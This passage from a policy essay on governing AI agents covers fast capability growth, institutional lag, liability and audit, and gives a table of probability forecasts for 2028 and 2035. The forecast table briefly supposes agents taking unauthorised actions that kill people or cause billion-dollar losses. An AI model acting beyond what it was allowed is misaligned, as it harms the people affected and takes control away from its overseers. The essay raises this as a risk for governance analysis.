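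Another measure is the length of task a model can complete, counted by how long the task takes a skilled person. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, calculated that this length doubled about every 3.5 months for models from 2024 and 2025. If that lasted for the 40 months of the Silver Bridge lag, tasks would become about 2,800 times longer, compared with about 50 times longer at the older doubling time of seven months. The post covers only coding, and it treats a return to the slower rate by the end of 2026 as a real possibility. At either rate, by the time a test written for today's agents became compulsory, a buyer would learn very little from it.

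Rapid progress also makes the test harder to write. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Even a company's own limits can be hard to apply in time. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

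Acceleration lengthens the lags in some ways, but it could also shorten them. If AI speeds up research in general, it might speed up the search for a theory of how models behave. However, bridge engineers had a sound theory of bending for decades before most of the famous collapses, and agent builders have no equivalent theory.

### Do institutions set the pace?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly but argue that people and organisations will determine how fast society changes. Their example is medicine, where AI may well find new drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years. They want to find out whether trials could be faster rather than accept the delay. Two of them had compared AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April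 2025).

They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their own tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading agents wrote. This fits the record on codification so far, since AI is excellent at proofs but hasn't yet produced a theory of agents. The three have a stake in these views because they are starting a research organisation based on them, but the history of SQL injection supports their case. The fix took more than a decade to become normal practice, and better AI wouldn't have shortened that delay much, because programmers already had the fix.

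The argument is less reassuring if organisations adopt agents faster than they learn to check them, because slow institutions can delay safeguards even more than they delay the benefits of AI. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that the use of AI in American critical infrastructure is growing faster than the ability to guard against its risks.

### Forecasts to 2028 and 2035

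These probabilities are rough judgements. They rest more on how each driver has worked than on the exact lags.

| Driver | What would happen | By end of 2028 | By end of 2035 | What would show the reasoning wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster | An agent's mistake or unauthorised action kills 10 people or directly costs $1 billion | 25% | 65% | Agents run hospitals, grids or payments with little supervision until 2035, without a loss on this scale |
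| Standards for records | Amazon, Microsoft and Google all support one standard for identifying agents and recording their actions | 60% | 90% | Rival formats still divide them in 2035 |
| Standards for judgement | A regulator sets a maximum error rate for ordinary business agents | 4% | 20% | A regulator does so by 2028, and agents that pass also do well in real use |
| Liability | A final US judgment makes a developer pay for an agent's unauthorised actions | 10% | 60% | Several such judgments by 2028, or courts still dismissing these cases in 2035 |
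| Certification and audit | A law makes leading developers use auditors whom they neither choose nor pay directly | 5% | 30% | Such a law by 2028 without a scandal first |
| Purchasing rules | US federal contracts generally require agents to meet a security standard | 35% | 80% | A suitable standard exists for years and federal buyers ignore it |
| Disclosure | US federal law requires developers to report agent incidents that did no serious harm | 15% | 50% | Developers share near-misses so freely that nobody needs a law |
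| Insurance | The EU or a US state makes leading developers insure against harm to outsiders | 4% | 25% | Insurers compete to offer this cover before any law requires it |

Compulsory licences for people who build ordinary business agents seem very unlikely, at about 1% by 2028 and 3% by 2035.

A disaster would change most of the other probabilities. The chance that Congress passes a binding safety law for agents by the end of 2028 is perhaps 45% if a disaster on the scale in the table happens by then, and about 20% if none does. Since the chance of such a disaster is 25%, the overall chance of a law is 0.25 × 45% + 0.75 × 20%, or about 26%. If a disaster had obvious American victims and a clear cause, and Congress still hadn't passed such a law two years later, the Silver Bridge would look like a poor comparison.

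The liability figure for 2028 is low because lawsuits take a long time and companies often settle. If California settles with OpenAI, the figure should drop from 10% to 5%. A stricter audit law would most likely follow an embarrassing failure. If an auditor hired under the accord approves a company's controls shortly before a serious incident that those controls should have prevented, the 2035 figure should rise from 30% to about 55%.

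The time to a usable theory is the hardest to forecast. A theory could fairly be called usable if it let builders predict an agent's failure rate to within a factor of two before running it, for a new task and a new model. The chance of having one is perhaps 5% by 2028 and 30% by 2035. Compilers took eight years to get a usable theory, and the same lag from 2025 would end in 2033, but agents may take longer because they have no equivalent of the formal grammars that compiler theory could build on.

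One outcome can't refute a forecast of 30%, but readers can score the whole set in 2035. The score is the average squared difference between each forecast's probability and its result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A score above 0.25 would mean that the forecasts were less useful than answering 50% every time. The test is imperfect because one disaster could bring about several of the laws in the table at once.
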